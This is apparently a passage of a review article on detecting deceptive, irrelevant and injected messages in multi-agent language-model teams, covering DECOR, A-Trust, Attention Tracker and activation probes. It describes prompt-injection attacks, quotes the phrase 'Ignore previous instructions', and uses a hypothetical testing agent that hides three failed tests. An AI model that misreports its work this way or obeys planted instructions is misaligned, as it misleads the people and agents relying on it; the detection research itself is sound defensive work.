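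One prediction did hold up. GPT-5.4-mini, a better builder than GPT-4.1-mini, found legal moves when given bad instructions, but seldom the right ones. The study scored every move from 0 to 6. Replacing GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-5.4-mini cut the share of moves in the lowest band (0 to 1) from 23% to 9%, but raised the share in the highest band (5 to 6) only from 24.7% to 25.8%.

That could be a bigger problem with a hostile sender. Everyone notices a failed move, but a wrong block may stay in place for many turns. A saboteur would choose false instructions that the builder can carry out, and a count of failed moves would not include them. VanderHoeven and colleagues leave hostile senders to future work.

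They also gave the builder the maxims as a checklist, asking it to consider which message was most informative, whether anything was false or misleading, whether the talk was on task and whether any wording was unclear. When GPT-4.1-mini filled every role and the builder had a tool for trying out moves before making them, the checklist raised the team's progress from 5.8 to 8.7 percentage points (p ≈ 0.05). With GPT-5.4-mini directors, the gain was negligible (7.9 to 8.4), perhaps because their instructions already needed less interpretation.

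### Scoring every fact four times

Cai, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *DECOR*, built a deception detector on Information Manipulation Theory, McCornack's account of deception as covert violation of the maxims. The detector needs the response and also the context that the sender had when writing it. It works in three steps:

1. One agent splits the context into single facts and gives each a weight. Background gets 1, facts that shape how a reader takes the response get 2, and facts on which its central claim depends get 3.
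2. Another agent compares each fact with the response and gives four scores, one per maxim. A score can be 0, 0.33, 0.66 or 1, where 1 means heavy manipulation.
3. The system averages the four scores for each fact, then combines the facts:

deception index = Σ (weight × average score) / Σ weights

The testing agent's reply from the payroll example, "The full test suite passed this morning", can show how this works. Suppose that its context contains three facts and that the auditing agent gives these invented scores:

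| Fact in the context | Weight | Quantity | Quality | Relation | Manner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program handles payroll | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The suite passed this morning | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three tests failed this afternoon | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The index is (1 × 0 + 2 × 0 + 3 × 0.50) / 6 = 0.25. If the auditor had treated the missing result only as an omission, with a 1 for Quantity and zeros elsewhere, the index would have been about 0.13. The reply and the missing fact are the same in both cases, so the index doubles only because the auditor describes the fault in three ways instead of one.

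Cai and colleagues tested DECOR on 600 responses that DeepSeek-R1 wrote under pressure to deceive. Two people labelled each response, and 47% were judged deceptive. Performance was measured by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random deceptive response above a random honest one, so random guessing would score 0.5. With GPT-4o as the auditor, DECOR reached 0.935, the best rival method reached 0.931, and asking GPT-4o directly whether a response was deceptive gave 0.899. The choice of auditor made more difference than the choice of method, with scores ranging from 0.875 when DeepSeek-V3.1 was the auditor to 0.974 when Claude Opus 4.6 was.

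Conversations with several turns were much harder. DECOR scored 0.654 on a set of 47, above the other methods' 0.304 to 0.597 but too low to rely on for any single conversation. Part of the reason may be that DECOR scores each turn separately and keeps the highest result, without showing the auditor the model's earlier replies, so it cannot detect when one reply contradicts another.

Most of the benefit in the single-turn result seems to come from making the auditor check one fact at a time, rather than from the four maxims. When Cai and colleagues kept the four scores but did not split the context into facts, AUROC fell to 0.891, no better than with the plain question about deception.

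They also removed each maxim in turn, and nearly every removal hurt performance slightly. Removing Quality generally hurt most, and they highlight a drop of 0.027 with o4-mini as the auditor. With GPT-5, the contributions were more even, and Manner and Relation also mattered. If each score caught a class of deception that the others missed, one would expect bigger losses.

For all 15 auditors, averaging the four scores also worked better on the 600 responses than taking the largest score. The gains in AUROC ranged from 0.004 for o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.058 for Qwen3-235B, and 13 of the 15 were 0.02 or less.

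Cai and colleagues attribute the advantage of averaging to models spreading their manipulation over several maxims instead of blatantly violating one. A simpler possible explanation is that the four scores are noisy measurements of much the same thing, so averaging them reduces the noise. Either way, one would not expect averaging to have this advantage if each deceptive response belonged to one of four classes.

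Some of the overlap comes from the scoring instructions. Under Quantity, the auditor must look for unconfirmed additions presented as fact, which Grice would have put under Quality. Under Relation, it must look for responses that work around a fact without engaging with it, which includes responses that omit the fact.

Deceptive responses scored higher than honest ones on all four maxims. Quality violations were the least frequent, although they outnumbered violations of Manner and Relation in the human messages that Morrison studied. Yet removing the Quality score tends to hurt performance most, which suggests that it carries information the other three scores lack.

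Two of DECOR's errors show the limits of the scheme. In one, an honest response mentioned a "focus on personal well-being", which the auditor took as a false hint of illness. This single misreading led it to give one fact high scores on all four maxims. In the other, a salesperson admitted that a product was not made for sensitive skin but still steered a customer with sensitive skin towards it, and the auditor gave zeros throughout.

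A receiving agent would also struggle to use DECOR as it stands. The contexts in the test often include the motive for deceiving, such as a bonus for creating the illusion of a discount. The coding agent does not have the testing agent's context. If it did, it could read about the afternoon failures there.

### Asking people and models which maxim a message breaks

Both studies rely on a language model to judge at least some of the breaches. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, compared such judgments with people's. They wrote short scenes, such as one in which someone asks how Alex's performance at a talent show went. The reply might say too little ("Alex sang a song"), say too much, be irrelevant ("Danny's performance was excellent"), use odd wording, or simply answer the question. They split the maxims into nine statements, such as "the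 answer is relevant in context", and asked 91 people whether a reply violated a given statement.

People mostly found no violation, while GPT-3.5-turbo flagged one almost every time. It rated even the straightforward answers as free of violations less than 10% of the time. A trust score built on its judgments would raise too many false alarms to be useful.

Some of the gap may come from the design, since each person judged one statement per reply while the model worked through the whole list. GPT-3.5-turbo is also a very old model, and newer ones may be far less quick to mark violations. The more interesting finding is that people's answers looked rather similar whichever kind of reply they had read. For most kinds, they marked Manner more often than any other maxim, but not for the replies with odd wording, which are the ones that should break it. Manner accounted for four of the nine statements,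 which may have inflated its share. Gilbert's participants had similar trouble matching replies to the maxims he meant those replies to break.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also found that a model can often work out what a speaker means without identifying the broken maxim. Their full system looked for a violated maxim and then proposed interpretations. Removing the first step made the system only slightly less accurate overall, and with GPT-4o, the strongest model they tried, neither version was more accurate than asking the model a single direct question.

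A newer comparison is more favorable to model judges, at least for some maxims. *Not What, But How* (Pawar, Masud and colleagues, 2026) had Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, label answers to Reddit questions, with a separate yes-or-no label for each maxim. Two people checked 150 cases. They accepted 94% and 92% of the Quality labels, but only 51% and 73% of the Relation labels, with Quantity and Manner in between. The Quality labels recorded whether an answer *seemed* genuine and reliable, not whether it was true, so those figures are less impressive than they look. The low figures for Relation fit Grice's admission that he found relevance hard to define.

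Very small language models provide only weak evidence that the maxims might be separate. *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (Askari, Zarrieß and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models prefer a reply that keeps a maxim to one that breaks it. Among four models trained on the least text, scores on the two Quantity maxims were strongly correlated (0.953), while Quality scores were largely unrelated to the rest. Among four models trained on more text, scores on Quality and the first Quantity maxim were strongly correlated (0.931). With only four models in each group, correlations can vary this much by chance.

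### One fault, several labels

On this evidence, the four maxims overlap, and a single message can violate several of them. Quality seems the most distinct, but an invented detail can count as both falsehood and padding. A detector should therefore be able to give a message several labels, and its users should not assume that the highest of the four scores identifies what is wrong with the message.

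The maxims can overlap and still mark more than one kind of fault. One way to count faults is to count repairs. The testing agent's reply breaches Quantity because it omits the afternoon run. It breaches Relation because a morning result does not settle whether the parser is ready now, and arguably Manner because the wording leaves open whether the result still holds. Adding one sentence about the three failed tests would fix all of these breaches. If the agent had also claimed to have run a security scan that it never ran, the reply would need a second repair, because the added sentence would not correct that claim. A system that adds up the four scores could count the omitted test run three times and the invented scan once.

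## A trust score computed from a model's attention

DECOR prompts a language model to judge each fact. A-Trust, short for Attention Trust Score, instead measures how a model distributes its attention as it reads a message. He, Dai and colleagues first posted it in June 2025. It scores messages on the six dimensions mentioned earlier (factual accuracy, logical consistency, relevance, bias, clarity and standard of writing), so one message can get several labels. Because a separate, small model reads the messages, A-Trust doesn't need access to the sender's model.

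### From attention weights to six scores

A language model splits text into tokens and processes them in layers, each of which contains several attention heads. As the model processes a token, each head gives a weight to every token so far and then passes on information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. If e_k is a head's raw score for token k, then

weight on token k = exp(e_k) / Σ exp(e_j)

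where the sum runs over all the tokens so far. The weights always add up to 1. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes this as a budget: the longer the text, the smaller the share available to any one token.

By default A-Trust uses Llama 3.1-8B, which dates from 2024 and has 32 layers with 32 heads in each. It works like this:

1. The model reads an ordinary agent profile, the task, the earlier messages and the new message. The profile is the same for every sender.
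2. A-Trust takes the weights that the last token gives to each token of the message. By that point the model has read the whole message.
3. For each head number, it combines the weights from all the layers with a geometric mean, then averages the result over the message's tokens. This reduces the message to 32 numbers, one per head.
4. Six logistic regressions, one per dimension, turn the 32 numbers into six scores. Each regression multiplies the numbers by fixed coefficients, adds them up, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. A higher score means a likelier breach.
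5. The system flags the message on every dimension where the score exceeds a threshold. It sends uncertain factual scores to a web search.
6. It keeps a record for each agent. If it has flagged more than 80% of an agent's messages over the last 20 queries, it removes the agent from the team.

A geometric mean falls sharply when any of its values is small. The geometric mean of 0.1 and 0.001 is 0.01, while their ordinary average is about 0.05. A head number therefore gets a high value only if the heads with that number attend to the message in nearly every layer. This is an odd thing to measure, because head 5 in one layer has no special connection with head 5 in the next. The averages may still be useful to a classifier, but each one is hard to interpret.

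The method took 0.41 seconds per message, compared with 11.71 seconds for asking the same model to grade the message in words. He, Dai and colleagues saw similar attention patterns in two other small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma3-4B, but considered Gemma less suitable because it has only eight attention heads per layer.

The coefficients come from training on Trust Violation, a dataset of over 20,000 messages that He, Dai and colleagues built. They designed each bad message to breach only one dimension. GPT-4o wrote most of the bad messages. To get an illogical one, for example, they asked it for contradictions or flawed reasoning in text that stayed grammatical and factually plausible. For code, they asked for a single logic error, such as a function that should check for even numbers but checks for odd ones. The false claims come from FEVER, an older collection of short statements for testing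 fact-checking systems.

Some of the breaches are extreme. In one example, a question about how much money Walter gets for his leftover apples is paired with an irrelevant answer about honey in Egyptian tombs, water on Mars and the migration of monarch butterflies. A hostile agent that steered a team towards a similar coding problem would be much harder to notice.

### Six dimensions, four maxims

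He, Dai and colleagues took their inspiration from Grice, but their dimensions and his maxims do not match one to one.

| Dimension | What the breaching messages contain | Closest maxim |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | False statements in coherent text | Quality |
| Logical consistency | Contradictions, flawed reasoning, code that computes the wrong thing | Quality, loosely |
| Relevance | Text that has nothing to do with the question | Relation |
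| Clarity | Vague, ambiguous or wordy text | Manner, and Quantity (padding) |
| Language | Bad grammar, spelling or punctuation, code with syntax errors | None, or Manner if the errors make the text obscure |
| Bias | Stereotypes and slanted wording | None |

Factual accuracy is stricter than Quality in one respect. An agent that passes on a well-supported falsehood follows both of Grice's specific Quality maxims but still fails on factual accuracy.

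Logical consistency fits under Quality, although it has no maxim of its own. Contradictory statements can't all be true, and a conclusion that doesn't follow from its premises lacks adequate evidence.

He, Dai and colleagues call the fifth dimension "language quality", which is easily confused with Grice's Quality. A badly spelled message can still be true, relevant, complete and easy to understand. As for bias, Grice set aside maxims that are "aesthetic, social, or moral in character", such as "Be polite", because he wanted only those tied to the particular purposes of talk. A stereotype that is false or unsupported also breaches Quality, but then the factual score should reflect that too.

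None of the six dimensions covers omission. Clarity comes closest, since He, Dai and colleagues asked GPT-4o for "vague, overly general" wording, and a vague answer often leaves out something the receiver needs. But the testing agent's reply, "The full test suite passed this morning", is specific, true, consistent, on topic, unbiased and grammatical, so a perfect scorer would pass it on all six dimensions.

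He, Dai and colleagues describe the dimensions as orthogonal, or independent. In their dataset this is largely true by design, because the instructions to GPT-4o ruled out more than one fault per message. Attackers have no reason to observe that limit, and many of the harmful messages described earlier breach two maxims at once.

### How many flags are right

He, Dai and colleagues chose each threshold to maximize the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. Their formula also subtracts the share of breaches missed and adds the share of other messages correctly let through, which doubles the difference but doesn't change which threshold is chosen.

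The table gives the results on Trust Violation. Its last column adds a calculation that is not theirs. It shows what share of the flags would be right if 5% of messages breached the dimension in question:

share of flags that are right = (0.05 × detection rate) / (0.05 × detection rate + 0.95 × false alarm rate)

| Dimension | Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Flags that are right, if 5% of messages breach |
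|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 72% |
| Clarity | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 36% |
| Language | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 45% |
| Logical consistency | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 36% |
| Bias | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 33% |
| Factual accuracy | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.33 | 13% |

Suppose 50 messages in 1,000 are irrelevant. The relevance score flags nearly all of them, plus 19 of the other 950, so about 72% of its flags are right. If 50 messages in 1,000 contain a false claim, the factual score flags about 46 of them, plus about 314 of the other 950. A receiver that discarded every message the factual score flagged would throw out nearly seven messages without a false claim for each one with a false claim.

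This is hard to see from the detection rates alone, since 0.91 looks only slightly worse than 0.99. He, Dai and colleagues recognise that the factual score is weak and suggest that the model may not know enough to judge some claims.

The rule that He, Dai and colleagues use to set thresholds makes sense when breaching messages are about as common as others and missed breaches are as bad as false alarms. If breaches are rare, a higher threshold is often better. In their figures for logical consistency, raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.70 lowers the detection rate from 95% to 91% and the false alarm rate from 8.6% to 6.2%. If 5% of messages were breaches, this change would raise the share of flags that are correct by about 7 percentage points.

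For each dimension, the "other" messages used to calculate the false alarm rate include ones that breach a different dimension. If the factual score flags a rambling or self-contradictory message that contains no outright falsehood, that counts as a false alarm, even though the warning might be useful to the receiver. The rates therefore reflect both how well the scores separate bad messages from sound ones and how well they separate one kind of bad message from another.

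The false-alarm rates on sound messages alone must be lower than those in the table, at least with the web search. If each of the six scores raised false alarms on sound messages at its rate in the table, independently of the others, about 54% of sound messages would get at least one flag. In teams working without an attacker, A-Trust flagged only 7% to 10% of messages.

That lower figure is a little too favourable, though, because it counts only messages from queries the team answered correctly. These teams got between 29% and 48% of queries wrong without an attacker or a defence, and the messages behind those wrong answers are the most likely to contain honest errors.

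### Results against four attacks

He, Dai and colleagues tested A-Trust on small teams of agents arranged as a chain, a tree or a fully connected group. The teams worked on physics questions, maths problems, short programming tasks, and general questions that need several steps of reasoning. The four attacks replaced messages in transit (Agent-in-the-Middle), sabotaged an agent's role description (AutoTransform), inserted errors into finished messages (AutoInject), or planted falsehoods (the NetSafe attack).

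They compared two simpler scores. The first, perplexity, measures how unlikely a message is according to the model, given the text before it. The second comes from prompting the model to rate the message on all six dimensions. The table below shows their average results, in percent, over the twelve combinations of task and layout.

| Attack | Harmful messages detected: A-Trust | Perplexity | Prompting | Attack success: no defence | A-Trust | Perplexity | Prompting |
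|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-in-the-Middle | 84 | 53 | 62 | 87 | 20 | 56 | 51 |
| AutoTransform | 82 | 57 | 62 | 62 | 45 | 54 | 53 |
| AutoInject | 87 | 59 | 63 | 61 | 45 | 54 | 53 |
| NetSafe | 81 | 54 | 60 | 59 | 46 | 53 | 52 |

A-Trust's detection rate was roughly 20 percentage points higher than prompting's, at about the same false alarm rate (8% and 7%, respectively). Perplexity had the lowest detection rate but also the lowest false alarm rate (4%), so it looks somewhat worse here than it would if the methods had equal false alarm rates.

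Attack success means a refused task for Agent-in-the-Middle and a wrong answer for the other three attacks. Undefended teams gave wrong answers 38% of the time even without an attack, and the three attacks raised that rate by 21 to 24 percentage points. Teams defended by A-Trust had a 40% error rate without an attack, and the same attacks raised it by only about 5 points. The raw success rates, which fell from about 60% to 45%, therefore make A-Trust look much less effective than it was.

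The paper's text and tables disagree in a few places. The text reports an accuracy loss of under 2% on clean tasks, but in the table the error rate rises by more than 2 points in six of the twelve combinations, and by 4.1 points for programming in the fully connected team. The text also says that A-Trust cut the success of AutoTransform and AutoInject by 30% to 60%, but the cuts in the tables range from 17% to 36%. The overall picture stays the same, but the tables are more reliable than the text.

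Giving the prompting method a stronger judge would make the comparison fairer and might narrow the gap. The method used Llama 3.1-8B as its judge, and in the DECOR tests the choice of judge mattered more than the choice of method. But a stronger model would need more compute per message, and speed is one of the main reasons for using attention.

A-Trust also worked when the agents ran on GPT-4o, a better model, and Llama 3.1-8B still scored their messages without retraining. Detection stayed between 79% and 89% on physics and maths, and false alarms fell to about 5%. On MetaGPT, a system that simulates a software company, detection of Agent-in-the-Middle messages ranged from 84.5% to 100% depending on the role under attack. The software design part of that test was probably tiny, since its only two values, 90.9% and 100%, are what 10 and 11 detections out of 11 would give.

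When three of the four agents in a team were hostile, detection fell to between 75% and 84%, and false alarms rose from about 9% to 15%.

The proportion of hostile agents in these tests also affects how useful a flag is. If one of four agents is hostile and all four send the same number of messages, a quarter of the messages are harmful, and at A-Trust's average rates nearly 80% of its flags would be right. If only 5% of messages were harmful, about 37% of its flags would be right.

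### Records for each agent

Combining flags over many messages solves much of this problem. In tests, this method always identified the hostile agent and never removed an agent from a team that was not under attack.

This is roughly what one would expect from the arithmetic. Suppose an agent sends one message per query and the system has an 80% chance of flagging each harmful message. The system removes the agent once it has at least 17 flags in 20 queries. The chance of that is about 41% for any run of 20, and a persistent attacker goes through many such runs. For an honest agent with an 8% chance of a false alarm on each message, the chance is practically zero.

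By the same arithmetic, the records would miss an agent that sends a harmful message on every other query. It would get flags on about 44% of its messages, and its chance of reaching 17 flags in any run of 20 is also practically zero. He, Dai and colleagues argue that senders who adapt to the score are not a practical threat, but they did not test this.

Removal helped most against Agent-in-the-Middle, where attack success fell to 2.5% or less. Against the other attacks it added almost nothing to message filtering, probably because most of the remaining errors were the team's own.

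The records also don't show who is to blame. Under Agent-in-the-Middle and AutoInject, the apparent sender wrote a sound message and something else altered it afterwards. Removing the apparent sender stops the harm, but the team loses an agent that did nothing wrong. An attacker that controls the channel can presumably alter the next agent's messages too.

### Whether attention tracks trust or format

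Attention weights differ between the good and bad messages in these experiments. He, Dai and colleagues support this with significance tests on the factual classifier. For example, more attention from head 28 raises the factual score and more from head 10 lowers it, and both effects are far too large to be chance. But a significance test can't show why the attention differs. It might differ because the message is false, or because false messages in the dataset have different surface features.

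Message length is the most obvious possible confounder. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that when a head's raw scores stay within fixed bounds, the weight on each item must shrink in proportion to 1/n as the number of items n grows. A-Trust averages attention over the message's tokens, so its 32 numbers depend on the message's length. For example, if a head spreads its attention evenly and the context contains 60 other tokens, each token of a 10-token message gets a weight of 1/70, while each token of a 300-token message gets 1/360. The shorter message's average is about five times higher, whatever the two messages say.

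The messages in Trust Violation seem to differ in just this way. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, had people take single facts from Wikipedia, write them as claims and then alter them. The claims average 9.4 tokens. One false message in Trust Violation reads, in full, "Kim Jong-il is alive." GPT-4o's off-topic answer about honey and butterflies runs to a long paragraph, and its instructions for unclear messages invited "excessive wordiness". (The dataset's documentation also includes a prompt for writing false answers to questions, so some of the false messages may be longer.)

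The wording of FEVER's claims can also give away their labels. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on the claims alone, without the evidence. It sorted them into supported, refuted and undecided with 61.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for always guessing the same answer. People had often altered claims by adding a negation, so 83% of the training claims containing "did not" were false.

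The classifiers therefore probably respond partly to format, though this is an inference that no one has tested on A-Trust. It could explain the odd pair of figures for factual accuracy, a high detection rate with a great many false alarms. A classifier that had learned to flag short, single-fact claims would catch nearly all the false ones, but would also flag true ones written in the same style.

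Similar detectors have failed in this way. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers that read a model's activations to spot harmful requests. On Llama 3.1-8B, one classifier scored over 99% on requests like those it had trained on, but detected only 29% and 42% of the harmful requests in two new collections. Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful content with something innocent but kept the sentence structure, turning a request about making a bomb into one about making bread. The classifiers still labelled most of these requests harmful. When GPT-4o reworded the innocent requests, accuracy on one set rose from 21% to 96%. These classifiers used activations, not attention, and looked for harmful requests, not faulty messages, so the parallel is only partial.

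Length has misled researchers before. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that measuring a response's length often detected hallucinations, which are a model's false or unsupported statements, as well as far more sophisticated methods did, or better. A-Trust most needs a comparison with a classifier based on length alone, and neither of its two baselines was one.

The best available control uses a different attention score on the same model, Llama 3.1-8B. This score measures how strongly each token attends to itself. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) had the model read answers built from a fixed template, such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438." They made answers wrong by changing only the number and irrelevant by changing the question that came before the answer, so the answers kept almost the same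 form throughout.

The trust score detected irrelevant answers with an AUROC of 0.96 across a mix of maths, history and counting questions, but scored only 0.55 to 0.60 on wrong answers, where 0.5 is guessing. Within a single subject, it did better on larger errors, reaching 0.86 for maths and 0.75 for history. Each figure comes from whichever layer worked best, so the figures somewhat overstate performance.

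This matches the order in A-Trust's own table, where relevance comes first and factual accuracy last, and suggests that the relevance score measures something real. A model uses attention to connect one part of a text to another, so an answer unrelated to the question should affect the attention pattern. A factual error, such as giving 46 × 53 as 2443 instead of 2438, makes much less difference to which words belong together.

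Attention does carry some signal for truth. Yeats and colleagues also compared each answer with versions of itself in which the number was slightly higher or lower. This removed most of the difference between subjects, and the attention score then detected even small errors with an AUROC of 0.89. But the method requires knowing exactly which part of the message to vary, which is easy with a number in a template and much harder with a colleague's report.

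There is also some evidence that A-Trust learned more than the format of its training data, though format may inflate its figures on Trust Violation. It caught most of the harmful messages in attacks that it had not trained on. Its detection rate was highest, at 87%, on AutoInject, which puts errors into part of an otherwise ordinary message and so shouldn't change the format much. The web search may account for some of that detection. The training messages probably share some questions with the tests, but He, Dai and colleagues left the physics questions out of training, and detection was as good on physics as on the rest.

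All of these tests used models that were small or dated from 2024. *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on somewhat newer ones. It describes a detector called AcMAS, which reads activations from the agent writing the message, not from a separate reader. AcMAS averages the activations from runs known to be normal, then flags an agent whose activations point in a sufficiently different direction from that average. With agents on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025, it caught 92% to 95% of compromised agents, with false alarm rates of 4% to 7%. Some of the attacks copied the format and style of ordinary queries, so it is less likely here that the detector was responding only to format.

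Xu and colleagues mention A-Trust but did not test AcMAS against it, so it is unclear which catches the same messages better. AcMAS needs access to the sender's own model, and its accuracy drops on a new kind of task until someone supplies 50 to 100 normal runs. It also produces only one score. A high score means the agent is not in its usual state, but someone still has to work out whether its message is false, irrelevant or incomplete.

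## Irrelevant, unclear and padded messages

A reader needs the task and the message to judge relevance, and a language model has both in its context. Padding and obscure wording are also visible in the message itself. False claims are harder to detect because the facts that refute them may not be in the context. This probably helps explain why A-Trust caught 99% of irrelevant messages and 98% of unclear ones, with far fewer false alarms than when checking for false claims.

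But many of A-Trust's irrelevant messages were very easy to spot. Planted instructions are also irrelevant, but they are harder to spot, and researchers have put much more work into detecting them.

### Planted instructions as irrelevance

Security researchers call a planted instruction a prompt injection. It is indirect when it arrives in something the agent reads while working, such as an email or a web page. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) applies the term to any text in a tool's output that sets the agent a task its user did not ask for, which is close to a definition of a breach of the maxim of Relation.

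The match isn't perfect, because some planted requests, like those in Edelman and colleagues' shared-pool test, resemble the user's own. A detector that flags departures from the task will presumably do worst on these requests.

Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, built an early detector of this kind. They noticed that just before a model starts its answer, certain attention heads normally give a lot of weight to the assigned instruction. If the data contains a line such as "Ignore previous instructions", those heads shift their weight to the inserted text. Their method works like this:

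1. The model reads 30 harmless sentences under a simple instruction, then reads them again with a competing instruction added.
2. For each head, the method measures how much weight the last token gives to the assigned instruction. It keeps a head only if the harmless average minus four standard deviations is still above the attacked average plus four standard deviations.
3. For a new text, it averages the weight that the kept heads give to the assigned instruction. A low average suggests a planted instruction.

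Suppose an attention head gives the instruction an average of 60% of its weight on harmless text, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and 20% under attack, with a standard deviation of 4. The method keeps this head because 60 minus four standard deviations (48) is more than 20 plus four standard deviations (36). On Llama 3-8B, the rule kept only about 0.3% of heads, or roughly three out of 1,024.

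Attention Tracker reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00 with five small models on two collections of short prompts. The attack types that succeeded most often also drew the most attention away from the instruction.

Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested the method on agents using AgentDojo, in which an agent works in simulated applications, such as a bank or the messaging service Slack, and its tools return text containing planted instructions. The average AUROC across the same five models was again 0.97 on short prompts but only 0.57 on AgentDojo, barely better than guessing. The AgentDojo figure is rough because it comes from just 51 cases.

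The length of the data may be part of the problem. Their version of the score divides a head's attention to the instruction by its attention to the instruction and data together. If a head spread its attention evenly, a 20-token instruction would score 0.25 next to 60 tokens of data and 0.01 next to 2,000, whether or not there was an attack. Hung and colleagues found that longer data made little difference, but AgentDojo also differs from the older tests in that its tool outputs are structured records instead of plain text. In one model, 42% of heads gave the instruction *more* attention under attack, and Attention Tracker's rule discards all such heads.

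Kawasaki and Lee then trained a classifier that uses every attention head and weights each by how well it separates attacks from harmless text. The classifier scored 0.94 on AgentDojo when trained on AgentDojo, but only 0.62 to 0.65 when trained on other collections. Attention does respond to planted instructions in agents' work, but the pattern learned from one kind of text may be of little use on another.

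### What activation probes pick up

Other detectors read activations. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on eight open-weight models, the largest being Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98 on applications, attacks and system instructions not seen in training. These figures are slightly inflated, because each comes from the layer that did best on the test.

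A probe on the small model Qwen3-8B also worked on conversations from other models, about as well as those models' own probes did. A receiver could therefore use a small open model to screen messages from a sender whose activations it can't see.

Kale and Vishwanath found a serious problem with the usual way of testing such probes. A simple classifier reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.98 using seven numbers about each conversation, such as the step the agent had reached and the length of the latest tool output, and nothing from the model itself. In AgentDojo, injections arrive at predictable moments and usually make the output longer, so a probe can score well by learning those two patterns.

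They therefore compared each attack with harmless text at the same point in the same task. A "clean twin" is that moment without the injection, and a "look-alike" keeps the injection's formatting but contains a harmless notice. They trained new probes with both among the harmless examples. The table shows the share of each kind of text that the probes flagged, as medians over six open models. The first figure in each pair is for applications the probe had seen in training, and the second is for new ones.

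| What the agent has just read | Should the probe flag it? | Standard training | Training with matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | No | 80%, 70% | 17%, 6% |
| Harmless look-alike | No | 98%, 94% | 11%, 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a human reader | No | 90%, 82% | 33%, 15% |
| Attack without special formatting | Yes | 98%, 95% | 96%, 58% |
| Attack that fooled the agent (stricter threshold) | Yes | 79%, 80% | 95%, 82% |

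The stricter threshold in the last row flags 1% of normal tool outputs from the training applications. Fitting the probe differently produced most of that row's improvement from 79% to 95%, since the same classifier reached 91% without the matched examples. The matched examples mainly reduced false alarms.

When attacks are rare, most of the probes' flags would be false alarms. If 1% of tool outputs carry an attack, a million outputs include 10,000 attacks. At the default threshold and in familiar applications, the standard probe flagged about 315,000 of every million outputs and the improved one 74,000, so at most 3% of the standard probe's flags and 14% of the improved probe's would be correct. Kale and Vishwanath therefore treat a probe as a first filter that sends suspicious text to a slower second check. They report that Anthropic runs injection probes on tool outputs in many of its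 products.

The third row, which covers harmless instructions such as "Please bring your laptop to Thursday's workshop," may matter most for multi-agent systems. Agents give each other instructions all the time, so a probe that reacts to anything phrased as an instruction would flag much of their normal traffic. The improved probe does better on these instructions, but no one has reported how it performs on messages between agents.

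*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) addresses a similar problem in skills, which are files of instructions that agents load from online marketplaces. A malicious command in a skill sits among many legitimate ones and "inherits their authority". The detector uses attention only to find the passages that the model treats most strongly as instructions, then judges those passages separately. Separating these steps seems sensible for agents' messages too, because attention can show which sentence the receiver is about to follow, but not whether it should.

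### From a flag to a safer action

A model can obey a planted instruction even when its activations show that one is present. Dong and colleagues use a probe to detect this signal, and when it fires, their system inserts a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning. In difficult AgentDojo settings, this cut the attack success rate from 47.2% to 2.9% on Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero on Qwen3.5-27B.

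AcMAS, the detector that compares an agent's activations with those from normal runs, can also push a flagged agent's activations back towards the normal average. Xu and colleagues report that teams completed 97% of their tasks with this correction, compared with 83% under methods that isolate the agent.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Readable Before Actionable* that a probe can tell instructions from data without identifying any change that would alter the agent's next action. They reduced attacks by editing activations at the planted text or just before the agent acted, using directions taken from the differences between runs in which the agent obeyed the attacker and runs in which it resisted. The same edits at random positions had little effect, and the useful directions transferred poorly from one channel to another.

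### Padding and obscurity

A message can violate the maxim of Quantity by omitting facts or by including unnecessary sentences, and a reader can see only the second in the message itself. Whether a sentence is unnecessary depends on the question. A list of forty passed tests is mostly padding if the coding agent asked whether the date parser is ready to merge, but it is the answer if the agent asked which tests ran. Detecting padding is therefore much like detecting irrelevance one sentence at a time, and a word count isn't enough.

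In Xie and colleagues' tests, padding mostly raised the cost of discussions. It might also help an attacker hide an instruction among pages of harmless records, if long tool outputs are part of what defeats Attention Tracker. Hung and colleagues' test with longer data suggests otherwise, and Kawasaki and Lee did not vary length on its own, so this is still a guess.

Obscurity is often less of a problem, because a capable reader can resolve it. In the Lego study, double instructions had no detectable effect on the builder. VanderHoeven and colleagues also describe a game between people in which a director says only "The long." The builder asks about the colours, another director supplies the missing colour, and the builder makes a move.

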